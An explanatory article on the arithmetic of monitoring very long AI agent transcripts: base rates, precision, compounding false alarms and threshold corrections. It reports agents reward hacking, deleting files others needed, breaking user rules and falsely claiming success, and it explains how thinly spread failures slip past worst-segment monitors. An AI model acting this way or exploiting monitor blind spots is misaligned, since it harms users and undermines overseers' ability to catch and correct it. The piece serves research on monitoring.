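# Finding rare failures in very long AI transcripts: base rates, false alarms and misses

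## Why are most alerts false when failures are rare?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own by running commands, calling other software and using the results to decide its next step. The record of one session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and a company with many users soon has millions of these records. Most are harmless, but occasionally an agent does something it should not have done, and the evidence may take up only a few lines. Nobody can read all the records, so developers use automated monitors to pick out the ones a person should look at. The reliability of the resulting alerts depends at least as much on how rare failures are as on how good the monitor is.

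*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several software teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the same deletion happened midway through a session lasting a working day, it would be one command of perhaps 30 tokens in a 300,000-token transcript full of directory listings, logs and abandoned scripts. It would also look much like the deletions the agent was right to make.

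A *transcript* is the full record of that session, with its instructions, reasoning, outputs, tool calls and tool results. A *segment* is a part of a transcript that a person or program judges separately, such as one action or one block of text. A *monitor* is an automated system that reads transcripts or segments and decides whether to raise an alert. Many monitors score each transcript or segment and raise an alert when the score passes a *threshold*. The deletion is a *local failure*, an unwanted action within a short stretch of the transcript rather than one spread over many steps.

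When a transcript contains a failure, an alert is a true positive and no alert is a false negative, or miss. When the transcript is harmless, an alert is a false positive and no alert is a true negative. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for AI monitors, grades them by their miss rate and their false positive rate, which it calls the "false alarm rate".

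A reviewer who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is that there is a real failure behind it. This is the monitor's *precision*, the share of its alerts that point to a real failure. Calculating precision requires the recall, the false positive rate and the *base rate*, which is the share of all monitored units that contain a failure.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a monitor reads N transcripts. The number with a failure is N × base rate, and the monitor flags a share of these equal to its recall. The number without one is N × (1 − base rate), and the monitor flags a share of these equal to its false positive rate. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts. N appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

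precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Recall is the probability of an alert given a failure, and precision is the probability of a failure given an alert. Bayes' rule relates the two. They are easy to confuse, but when failures are rare they can differ by a factor of a hundred.

When failures are rare, a monitor checks so many transcripts without one that even a low false positive rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks a million transcripts, of which 1 in 10,000 contains a failure. On average, it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag about 10,000 other transcripts, so about 99% of its alerts would be false.

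| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Precision is therefore 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would open around 112 alerts for each real failure found.

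Raising recall barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 failures at the same false positive rate would have a precision of 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to 8.3%. For half the alerts to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alert for every 11,000 harmless transcripts. This follows from the odds form of the same rule, in which the odds that an alert is real equal the odds of a failure before any alert, multiplied by recall / false positive rate. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 and the multiplier is 90. Because recall can't exceed 100%, a much larger multiplier requires a much lower false positive rate.

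The next table gives the precision of a monitor with 90% recall at other base rates. In the top row, half the examples are failures, as in many laboratory tests.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

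Each time the base rate falls tenfold, the false positive rate must also fall roughly tenfold for the share of false alerts to stay the same.

### The same problem in computer security

Security researchers had this problem with software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that the false alarm rate is what limits such software. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging a test for it. In Axelsson's medical example, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If someone tests positive, the chance that they are ill is about 1%.

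To apply this to computer break-ins, Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably has other duties. It produces a million log records a day. There are perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to a more believable 70% reduces that only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so this higher rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer could in principle investigate all 102, but Axelsson worried that they would soon stop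 bothering.

All these volumes are assumptions, and Axelsson calls the probabilities subjective, but the conclusion holds even if they are off by a good deal because it rests on orders of magnitude. Among the detectors published at the time, those that flagged anything unusual had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the scenario allowed. Some of those that matched logs against known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but in the largest evaluation their recall fell sharply on new attacks. Axelsson estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms from the weaker systems would be correct. He also expected little improvement from better hardware, because faster computers write more log records without a matching increase in the number of intruders.

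Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that the best false positive rates had improved about tenfold, while the volume of data had grown by far more. Erbacher's example is a network with 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day (a 2011 figure), or about 120 million packets an hour. At a typical false positive share of 0.37%, a detector would raise about 443,000 false alerts an hour. An analyst reviews about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

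No organisation works like that, and the number is best read as an illustration of what happens when a detector judges every packet on its own. Erbacher grants that counting by session would give a less drastic number, and that software could remove duplicate alerts before an analyst saw them. The paper's criticism of terminology is of more lasting use. Erbacher found that some research papers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of harmless cases flagged, others the share of alerts that are false, and others the share of attacks missed. In the million-transcript example, those three quantities are 1%, 99.1% and 10%. Erbacher also objects to accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. The example supports this objection, because the monitor is 99.0% accurate, while one that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

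*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) gives a practical example. Attackers sometimes misuse tools that come with the operating system instead of planting their own malicious programs, and Stamp built a detector that reads the text of each command and judges whether it is such an abuse. On test data, its average recall was 99.0% and its average precision 99.8%. In a trial on a virtual machine, it flagged all 83 malicious commands, while Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, caught 8. Some of the 83 came from the detector's training data, which made the trial easier. When Stamp then ran the detector on a live stream of commands from many client machines, it produced far more false positives than expected.

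Stamp attributes this to the base rate, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. If the test data were evenly split between malicious and harmless commands, those averages imply a false positive rate of about 0.24%, and with one malicious command in 10,000, only about 4% of alerts would be real. But the detector's false positive rate may also have risen, because real machines run commands that the test data lacked. The paper doesn't count the live false positives, so we can't separate the two causes. Stamp recommended filtering the detector's output before it reaches an analyst.

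Knowing about the base-rate fallacy has not stopped researchers from committing it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a review of common errors in the field, surveyed researchers whose papers it had examined. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and only 46% thought it easy to avoid.

### Scores from balanced test sets

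Researchers also tend to test AI monitors on sets where failures are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. In the test sets that mixed harmless and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. Researchers have a good reason to build test sets this way, because they can't collect a million transcripts to find a hundred failures. Such sets can still be used to measure recall and the false positive rate, but the precision they give, and any score that includes it, doesn't apply when failures are rarer.

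*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports both kinds of number for the same monitors. It consists of 1,000 paired accounts of an agent working through a task in 5 to 10 steps, in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In one account of each pair the agent is honest throughout, and in the other it pursues a hidden unethical aim, with early steps that each look innocent on their own. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether the agent will act unethically. This is harder than finding a bad action in the text, so the miss rates below would be a poor guide to how often monitors miss something like a deleted file. The relevant result is the change from the second column to the last.

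The main score is F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. The researchers measured it on a set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, then recomputed precision as if only 8% of cases were bad.

| Model used as monitor | F1, balanced set | Miss rate | Precision at 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
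| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table but also the largest share of false alerts. Nine in ten alerts from gpt-oss-120B are correct, though it misses most failures and has the lowest F1. The researchers required a useful monitor to have a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, which they considered lenient. No model in this comparison met both requirements.

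The clearest example is a smaller model, Gemma3-4B, which had an F1 of about 0.67. A monitor that flags everything also gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. In three of the five domains, Gemma3-4B missed nothing and had a precision of exactly 8% at a base rate of 8%, which is the result of flagging everything.

Even 8% is probably too high a base rate. *PreAct-Bench* takes the figure from studies of malicious requests that people type into chatbots, which it describes in a footnote as only the closest available stand-in for misbehaviour by the models themselves. Gemma3-27B's results imply a false positive rate of about 14%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,600 alerts would be a real failure.

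The same applies to *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark on when to intervene against agents that break their instructions. The best monitor it tests, a language model acting as judge, has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. When 8.1% of cases are bad, 60% of its alerts are real. That 8.1% is the rate in the benchmark's own test set, though the paper calls it realistic. If 1 in 10,000 cases were bad, under 0.2% of the monitor's alerts would be real. Another monitor, which matches fixed patterns, catches 86% of bad cases and flags 78% of harmless ones. In the test set, 8.9% of its alerts are real, barely more than the 8.1% a reviewer would get by opening cases at random.

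The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a popular measure that does not depend on the base rate, so a monitor can have a high AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested has an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold fixed in training and 2% of sessions under attack, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be real, a precision of 7.6%. With 0.1% of sessions under attack, the precision would be 0.4%. A monitor for rare failures needs a very low false positive rate, but AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including those with false positive rates too high to be usable.

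A benchmark may still show which monitor is best. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers, argues that the tools rank in the same order at any base rate, even though only 4% of the references flagged by GPT-5.1 were actually bad when 2% of all references were bad. This is correct if the tools are ranked by the ratio of recall to false positive rate, because a change in the base rate multiplies every tool's odds of a flag being correct by the same factor. A ranking by F1 can change with the base rate, as it did for Gemma3-27B and GPT-5.4 above. The argument also assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the monitor moves from the laboratory to real traffic.

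When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are false depends heavily on which harmless sessions the monitor is run on. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision (the share of flagged sessions that were attacks) ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of the two. Abbasi and colleagues also ran the released prompt of AlignmentCheck, a monitor in which a language model judges each action, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. Its recall was nearly identical on two benchmarks (88% and 87%), but it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on the first and 31.3% on the second. At the same 2% attack rate, that means a precision of 32% on the first and 5% on the second.

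GPT-5.4's 100% precision in the table means that it raised no false alarms in the test, but the test was too small to establish a very low false positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, yet they calculated that its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. A rate of 0.4% would barely affect precision on a balanced test set, but with failures in 1 transcript in 10,000, it would leave the detector with a precision of about 2%.

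### There is no single base rate

The failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration rather than a measured rate, and some kinds of failure are common. The example of the deleted cache file comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its test of "reward hacking" (cheating to complete an ordinary task) puts each model through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

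At those two rates, the formula implies that 99% of alerts from the monitor in the worked example would be real for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 42% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that switched its agents to a model that cheats less could therefore see a much larger share of false alerts, even with the same monitor. The measured rates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and across that interval the same monitor's precision ranges from 52% to 88%.

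These rates come from test scenarios where cheating was possible and often tempting, so they are a poor guide to an average working session. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated, against 44% of those with one. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Failures of this kind come in clusters, so a base rate averaged over a whole company's traffic would be wrong for nearly every part of it. The rate also depends on instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on hacking exercises, a strict warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%.

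The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more. NIST, the US standards agency, cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which the more capable models generally cheated more often. CyberScoop reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no link between cheating and capability, and suspect that training methods explain why some models cheat more than others.

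A reported failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure and which runs are in the denominator. Kouremetis lists three findings about cheating on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit found it behind 37.1% of passes. Kouremetis concludes that the earlier estimates were far too low. That may be right, but NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while the other two are shares of successful runs. Definitions of cheating also vary. NIST counts any solution that violates what the evaluator intended, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule, and a stricter definition would give a lower rate from the same logs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how often agents announce success when they have failed, and its rates also depend on the denominator.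 They did so in 3% of failed runs in one customer-service setting, 45% to 48% of failed runs in others, and 75.8% of coding agents' runs that ended with an explicit claim about their status.

For the most serious failures, there may be no count of total sessions from which to calculate a base rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against what their users wanted, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. No one knows how many sessions those cases came from, so the list shows that such failures happen but doesn't give a rate to use in the formula. Figures from companies that monitor their own traffic come closer to giving a rate.

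Changing the unit of counting can change the base rate by orders of magnitude. If a developer cuts each of the million transcripts into 200 segments and has the monitor judge each segment separately, the same 100 failures, each within a single segment, are now among 200 million segments. The base rate drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million, and the monitor has 200 chances to raise a false alarm on every harmless transcript.

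## What does length alone do to false alarms and misses?

A monitor may become less accurate as transcripts grow. But length would cause trouble, through arithmetic alone, even for a monitor that judged each segment equally well however long the transcript was. Such consistency is possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated check on the commands of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and its block rate stayed flat however long the session was.

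### How false alarms add up

Suppose the monitor judges each of the n segments in a transcript separately and raises an alert if it flags any of them. Let f be its false positive rate per segment. It passes a harmless segment with probability 1 − f. If its errors on different segments are independent, it passes all n with probability (1 − f)^n, so

probability of flagging a harmless transcript = 1 − (1 − f)^n

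With f = 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless transcript is 0.1% for one segment, 1.0% for 10, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. While n × f is small, the chance is about n × f, so a transcript ten times as long is about ten times as likely to cause a false alarm. The growth slows only because more of the harmless transcripts have already been flagged.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the formula to monitors that read a model's internal activations. A 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40.1% per task when the monitor has ten chances to raise an alarm. Gao objects that researchers validate these monitors on dataset rows, while operators have to deal with false alarms on whole tasks, and the rate per row doesn't determine the rate per task.

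Anthropic's check on Claude Code's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If errors were independent, it would wrongly block at least one call in 33% of harmless sessions with 100 such calls, and in 98% of those with 1,000. Anthropic says this rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false positive ended the session. Instead, the agent receives a refusal and usually finds another way to proceed.

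Breast screening data can be used to check the formula. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analysed almost 3 million mammograms from about 900,000 women. Among women who had a digital mammogram every year, 8.2% of examinations led to a false recall, in which the radiologist called the woman back but no cancer was found. If errors were independent, 57.5% of women would have at least one false recall in ten years, which is close to the study's estimate of 56.3%. For a newer three-dimensional method, with false recalls in 6.8% of examinations, the results are also close, at 50.6% from the formula and 49.6% from the study. The study used a statistical model to estimate its ten-year figures because the women had only 3.3 examinations each on average.

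### Does a longer transcript contain more failures?

The effect of length on precision depends on how the base rate changes as transcripts grow. The table covers two cases for a monitor with f = 0.1% and a recall of 90% on the failing segment. In the first, 1 transcript in 10,000 contains a single failure, whatever its length. In the second, 1 segment in 10,000 is a failure, so longer transcripts contain more failures. The last column gives the number of segment alerts from a million transcripts in the second case.

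| Segments per transcript | Harmless transcripts flagged | Precision, failures fixed per transcript | Precision, failures fixed per segment | Segment alerts, failures fixed per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 1,090 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 10,900 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.09% | 8.3% | 109,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.014% | 8.3% | 1,090,000 |

In the first case, a million transcripts always contain 100 failures, and the monitor catches 90 of them. As transcripts lengthen to 1,000 segments, false alerts grow from 1,000 to about 632,000, even though the monitor's accuracy on each segment stays the same. The alerts are then almost useless. A reviewer who opened transcripts at random would find a failure in 0.010% of them, and one who opened only flagged transcripts would find the failing segment marked in 0.014%.

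A careless evaluation could even show an improvement. If it counts a failing transcript as caught whenever the monitor flags anything in it, recall at 1,000 segments is 96% instead of 90%, because the monitor often flags a harmless segment in a transcript where it missed the failure. A reviewer who looked only at the flagged segment would still miss the failure.

In the second case, failures and false alarms grow at the same rate, so the precision of a segment alert stays at 8.3%. Monitoring a thousand times as much text means reviewing a thousand times as many alerts and finding a thousand times as many failures. The number of segment alerts doesn't depend on how the text is divided into transcripts.

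A fixed rate per transcript suits failures that depend on the session's purpose or can happen only once in it. For example, a user may have a harmful aim whether the session is short or long, and an agent writes only one final report in which it could lie. A constant rate per segment suits failures that any action has some chance of causing, such as deleting a file that someone else needs. Even then, most segments may give no opportunity for the failure. A 300,000-token transcript might be mostly log output, with three points at which the agent could have deleted anything important.

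*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts "safety-critical opportunities" instead of turns. If an agent that has behaved safely so far has a probability of at least ε of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the probability that it breaks a rule at least once in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. This is the compounding formula applied to the agent's failures, and in this form it doesn't require the opportunities to be independent.

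Their experiments suggest that ε itself can rise with length. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to clean up an inbox but to ask before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume. Across all the scenarios, GPT-5.5 finished the task while breaking the user's rule in 12.4% of runs when the unrelated conversation was long and the user didn't repeat the rule. The rate was 1.0% when the conversation was short or the user repeated the rule. For failures of this kind, a monitor's precision per segment alert would be higher in longer transcripts, because more of the segments would contain real failures.

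Researchers have also looked for a constant rate in ordinary task failures. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths aren't enough to determine whether it does. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain, so the overall failure rate seems to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task.

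Zhao then tested directly whether length affects accuracy on the early steps. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model, Qwen3 30B, also did worse on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. It succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant rate would give 33.0%. These are failures to finish a task correctly, and harmful actions may follow a different pattern, but the results are a reason to doubt that a rate measured in short sessions will hold in long ones.

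Whether failures appear to rise or fall with length can depend on whether they are counted per run or per event. In *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, the share of runs with at least one safety violation rose from 12% on single-action tasks to 60% on long ones. But exposure to unsafe states per triggering event fell with task length, because long tasks contain many more of these events.

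### The price of a fixed false positive rate

Reviewers can't read 632,000 false alerts, so the obvious response is to make the monitor stricter on long transcripts. Statisticians call this correcting for multiple testing. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

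Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Someone searching for a particle of unknown mass scans a range of masses for an excess of events, and some excess is likely to turn up by chance. The trial factor is how many times more likely a chance excess is somewhere in the range than at one point chosen beforehand. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, gave a fast way to estimate it. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives trial factors of about 20 to 30 for the Higgs boson searches and about 300 for a search for gamma rays from galaxy clusters. The monitor above has a trial factor of 95 on a transcript of 100 segments.

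To hold the false positive rate at 1% per transcript, a monitor that checks n segments needs a much lower rate per segment. The Bonferroni correction sets the segment rate at 1%/n. This keeps the transcript rate at or below 1% even if errors are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The Šidák correction solves the compounding formula for f, giving 1 − 0.99^(1/n), which makes the transcript rate exactly 1% when errors are independent. For 1,000 segments, the two corrections give 0.001% and 0.001005%, so the choice hardly matters.

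A lower false positive rate requires a higher threshold, which misses more failures. This example assumes that segment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless segments and 4 for failing ones. For a transcript of 100 segments, the Šidák rate is 0.01005%, so the threshold is 3.72, the score that this share of harmless segments exceeds. Recall is Φ(4 − t), where t is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At a threshold of 3.72, recall is Φ(0.28), or 61%.

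The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths, and for failures that stand out less (3 standard deviations) or more (6).

| Segments | Segment false positive rate | Threshold | Recall at 3 | Recall at 4 | Recall at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% | 61% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | 10% | 40% | 96% |

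With a separation of 4 standard deviations and 100 failures in a million transcripts, reviewers would receive about 10,000 false alerts at every length. The number of failures among the alerts would fall from 95 for the shortest transcripts to 40 for the longest, because the highest of 1,000 harmless scores is often about as high as the score of a real failure. This would happen even though the monitor is very good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.998.

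A separation of 4 is also slightly better than Anthropic's check on Claude Code achieved. That check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and its false positive rate was 0.4%. If the scores were normally distributed, these rates would correspond to a separation of about 3.6. Limiting false alarms to 1% of sessions with 100 checked actions would then raise the miss rate from 17% to about 54%. This is a rough estimate, because 52 cases are few and the check gives yes-or-no verdicts in two stages instead of one adjustable score.

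The threshold rises slowly, though. Donoho and Jin give its growth for large n as the square root of 2 ln n. Going from 1,000 segments to a million would raise it only from 4.26 to 5.61. Failures that stand out are therefore still caught in much longer transcripts, as the last column shows, and the additional misses are failures that already scored near the threshold. If harmless segments produce extreme scores more often than they would under a normal distribution, which is plausible for a monitor that occasionally misunderstands a command completely, the threshold has to rise faster and recall falls further.

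Psychologists use a similar model for people who look for a target among distractors. *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* describes a version in which the observer compares each item with the target and reports that it is present if the best match passes a criterion. Since any item might be the target, the observer has to monitor all of them, and *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors* notes that each one adds noise to the decision. In the experiment in *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people found fewer of the targets as the search area grew, while their false alarm rate didn't change measurably, which matches the pattern in the table. They may also have left more of the larger areas unsearched, so noise may not be the full explanation.

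How far "elsewhere" extends is partly a choice. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) discusses whether it should cover one distribution, a whole programme of searches or every analysis at a laboratory, and adds a "look-elsewhen" effect for data that researchers check repeatedly as it accumulates. The corrections above cover one transcript. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% across a million transcripts of 1,000 segments each would require a threshold of 6.7, and recall at a separation of 4 would be about 0.3%. A company that wants to catch more than a tiny fraction of failures therefore has to accept regular false alerts, and how many it accepts depends on how much reviewer time it is willing to give them.

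### When errors are correlated

A monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes an authorised deployment script for an attack, it will probably do so each time the agent runs the script. According to Gao, if the false positive rate per segment is f, the rate for a task with n segments lies between f and n × f, however the errors depend on each other. With f = 0.1% and 1,000 segments, the range is 0.1% to 100%, so you can infer very little about the rate per task from the rate per segment alone.

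Suppose all the false alarms come from one type of work, such as security testing, which makes up 10% of transcripts. The monitor flags 1% of segments in those transcripts and none elsewhere, so the average is still 0.1% per segment. At 1,000 segments, nearly every security transcript would cause a false alarm and no others would, so the monitor would flag only 10% of harmless transcripts, compared with 63% if the errors were independent. False alarms in breast screening are also unevenly spread, though less sharply. Among women in their forties who had three-dimensional mammography every year, Ho and colleagues estimated a ten-year probability of a false recall of 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breast tissue and 67% for those with extremely dense tissue.

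Correlation can be described by an effective number of segments, which is the number of independent segments that would produce the observed share of flagged transcripts. If that share is F, the effective number is ln(1 − F) / ln(1 − f). In the security example it is about 105, not 1,000. The idea comes from physics, where, as *The Greedy Bump Bias* (2026) explains, a search range behaves as if it contained a certain number of independent regions. Gross and Vitells found that the trial factor grows with the significance of the excess, so an effective number estimated at a lenient threshold may be too low at a strict one.

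Measuring the false positive rate on whole transcripts is safer. A developer can take the highest segment score from each of many harmless transcripts and choose a threshold that only 1% of those highest scores exceed. This requires no assumption about how segments within a transcript depend on one another, but each transcript supplies only one data point, however long it is. Gao calculates that establishing a threshold with a false positive rate of at most 5%, at 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

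Those cases also have to resemble the ones the monitor will later be used on. In one of Gao's tests, each case was a set of ten attempts by an agent at the same task, and the thresholds should have kept false alarms to 10% of cases. On new tasks, the rate was between 18.7% and 20.0%. The error would be more predictable if a threshold set on short transcripts were applied to long ones.

Monitors that have to decide while the agent is still working can use a different kind of correction, a sequential test. *E-valuator* (2025) presents one that keeps a running ratio of how probable the scores so far would be in a run that will end badly to how probable they would be in a run that will end well. In good runs the expected value of this ratio stays at 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, regardless of the run's length or how its scores depend on one another. *Online Safety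 Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that this threshold is conservative, and that calibrating it on past runs catches more failures but weakens the guarantee. The method suits failures that show gradually. If bad runs tend to look bad throughout, hours of ordinary behaviour will push the ratio far below 1, and a single bad command may not raise it to 100.

### Repeated and spread-out failures

The monitor has only one chance to catch a local failure, but it has ten if the agent repeats the same unwanted action in ten segments. At 1,000 segments and a separation of 4, the monitor catches a single failing segment 40% of the time. If its errors on the ten segments were independent, it would catch at least one of them 99.4% of the time. But it is likely to misjudge the same action in the same way each time, so the true figure is somewhere between 40% and 99.4%.

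Many failures leave more than one trace. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents that work with a user's files and applications, examined 4,461 unsafe runs at checkpoints covering stages such as planning, acting and delivering the result. Of these runs, 97.7% had evidence at two or more checkpoints and 86.7% at three or more. But traces at different stages may not be equally easy to recognise. For example, a plan to "free up disk space" looks harmless until the agent picks the wrong directory.

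*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which roughly this happened. An agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. But across the study's 2,518 runs, mistakes tended to cluster, and a step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. These were mostly task mistakes, not harmful acts. If harmful acts cluster too, assuming a constant rate per segment overstates how many transcripts contain one. At 1 failing segment in 10,000, a million transcripts of 1,000 segments would include about 95,000 with a failure if failures were independent, but only about 10,000 if they came in groups of ten.

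A failure can also be spread so thinly that no segment looks bad. Suppose that 30 of 100 segments each score only 1 standard deviation above the harmless mean. A monitor that compares the highest score with a threshold of 3.72 flags such a transcript about 10% of the time. Setting a threshold on the total of all 100 scores instead would catch 75%, at the same 1% false positive rate. But the total catches only 3% of failures confined to a single segment at 4 standard deviations, compared with 61% for the highest score.

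Donoho and Jin showed that when fewer than about the fourth root of n scores come from real signals, a test based on the highest score detects them about as well as any test could. When there are more, up to about the square root of n, it can miss signals that a better test would find. For 1,000 segments, those limits are roughly 6 and 32, although the theory is strictly about much larger numbers. Flagging a transcript by its worst segment is therefore a reasonable choice for local failures, but relying on it is risky for failures that unfold over dozens of steps.

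### One verdict on the whole transcript

A monitor that reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict has only one chance to raise a false alarm, so false alarms don't accumulate across segments. But it has to detect the same 30 tokens in far more text, with no more information about their location than a segment monitor has. Donoho and Jin's result implies that, if it used only the same segment scores, it could do little better on a local failure than flagging the highest one. It can do better by using context. A deletion may look routine until the monitor connects it with an instruction from 200,000 tokens earlier, so reading the whole transcript can raise the failing segment's score.

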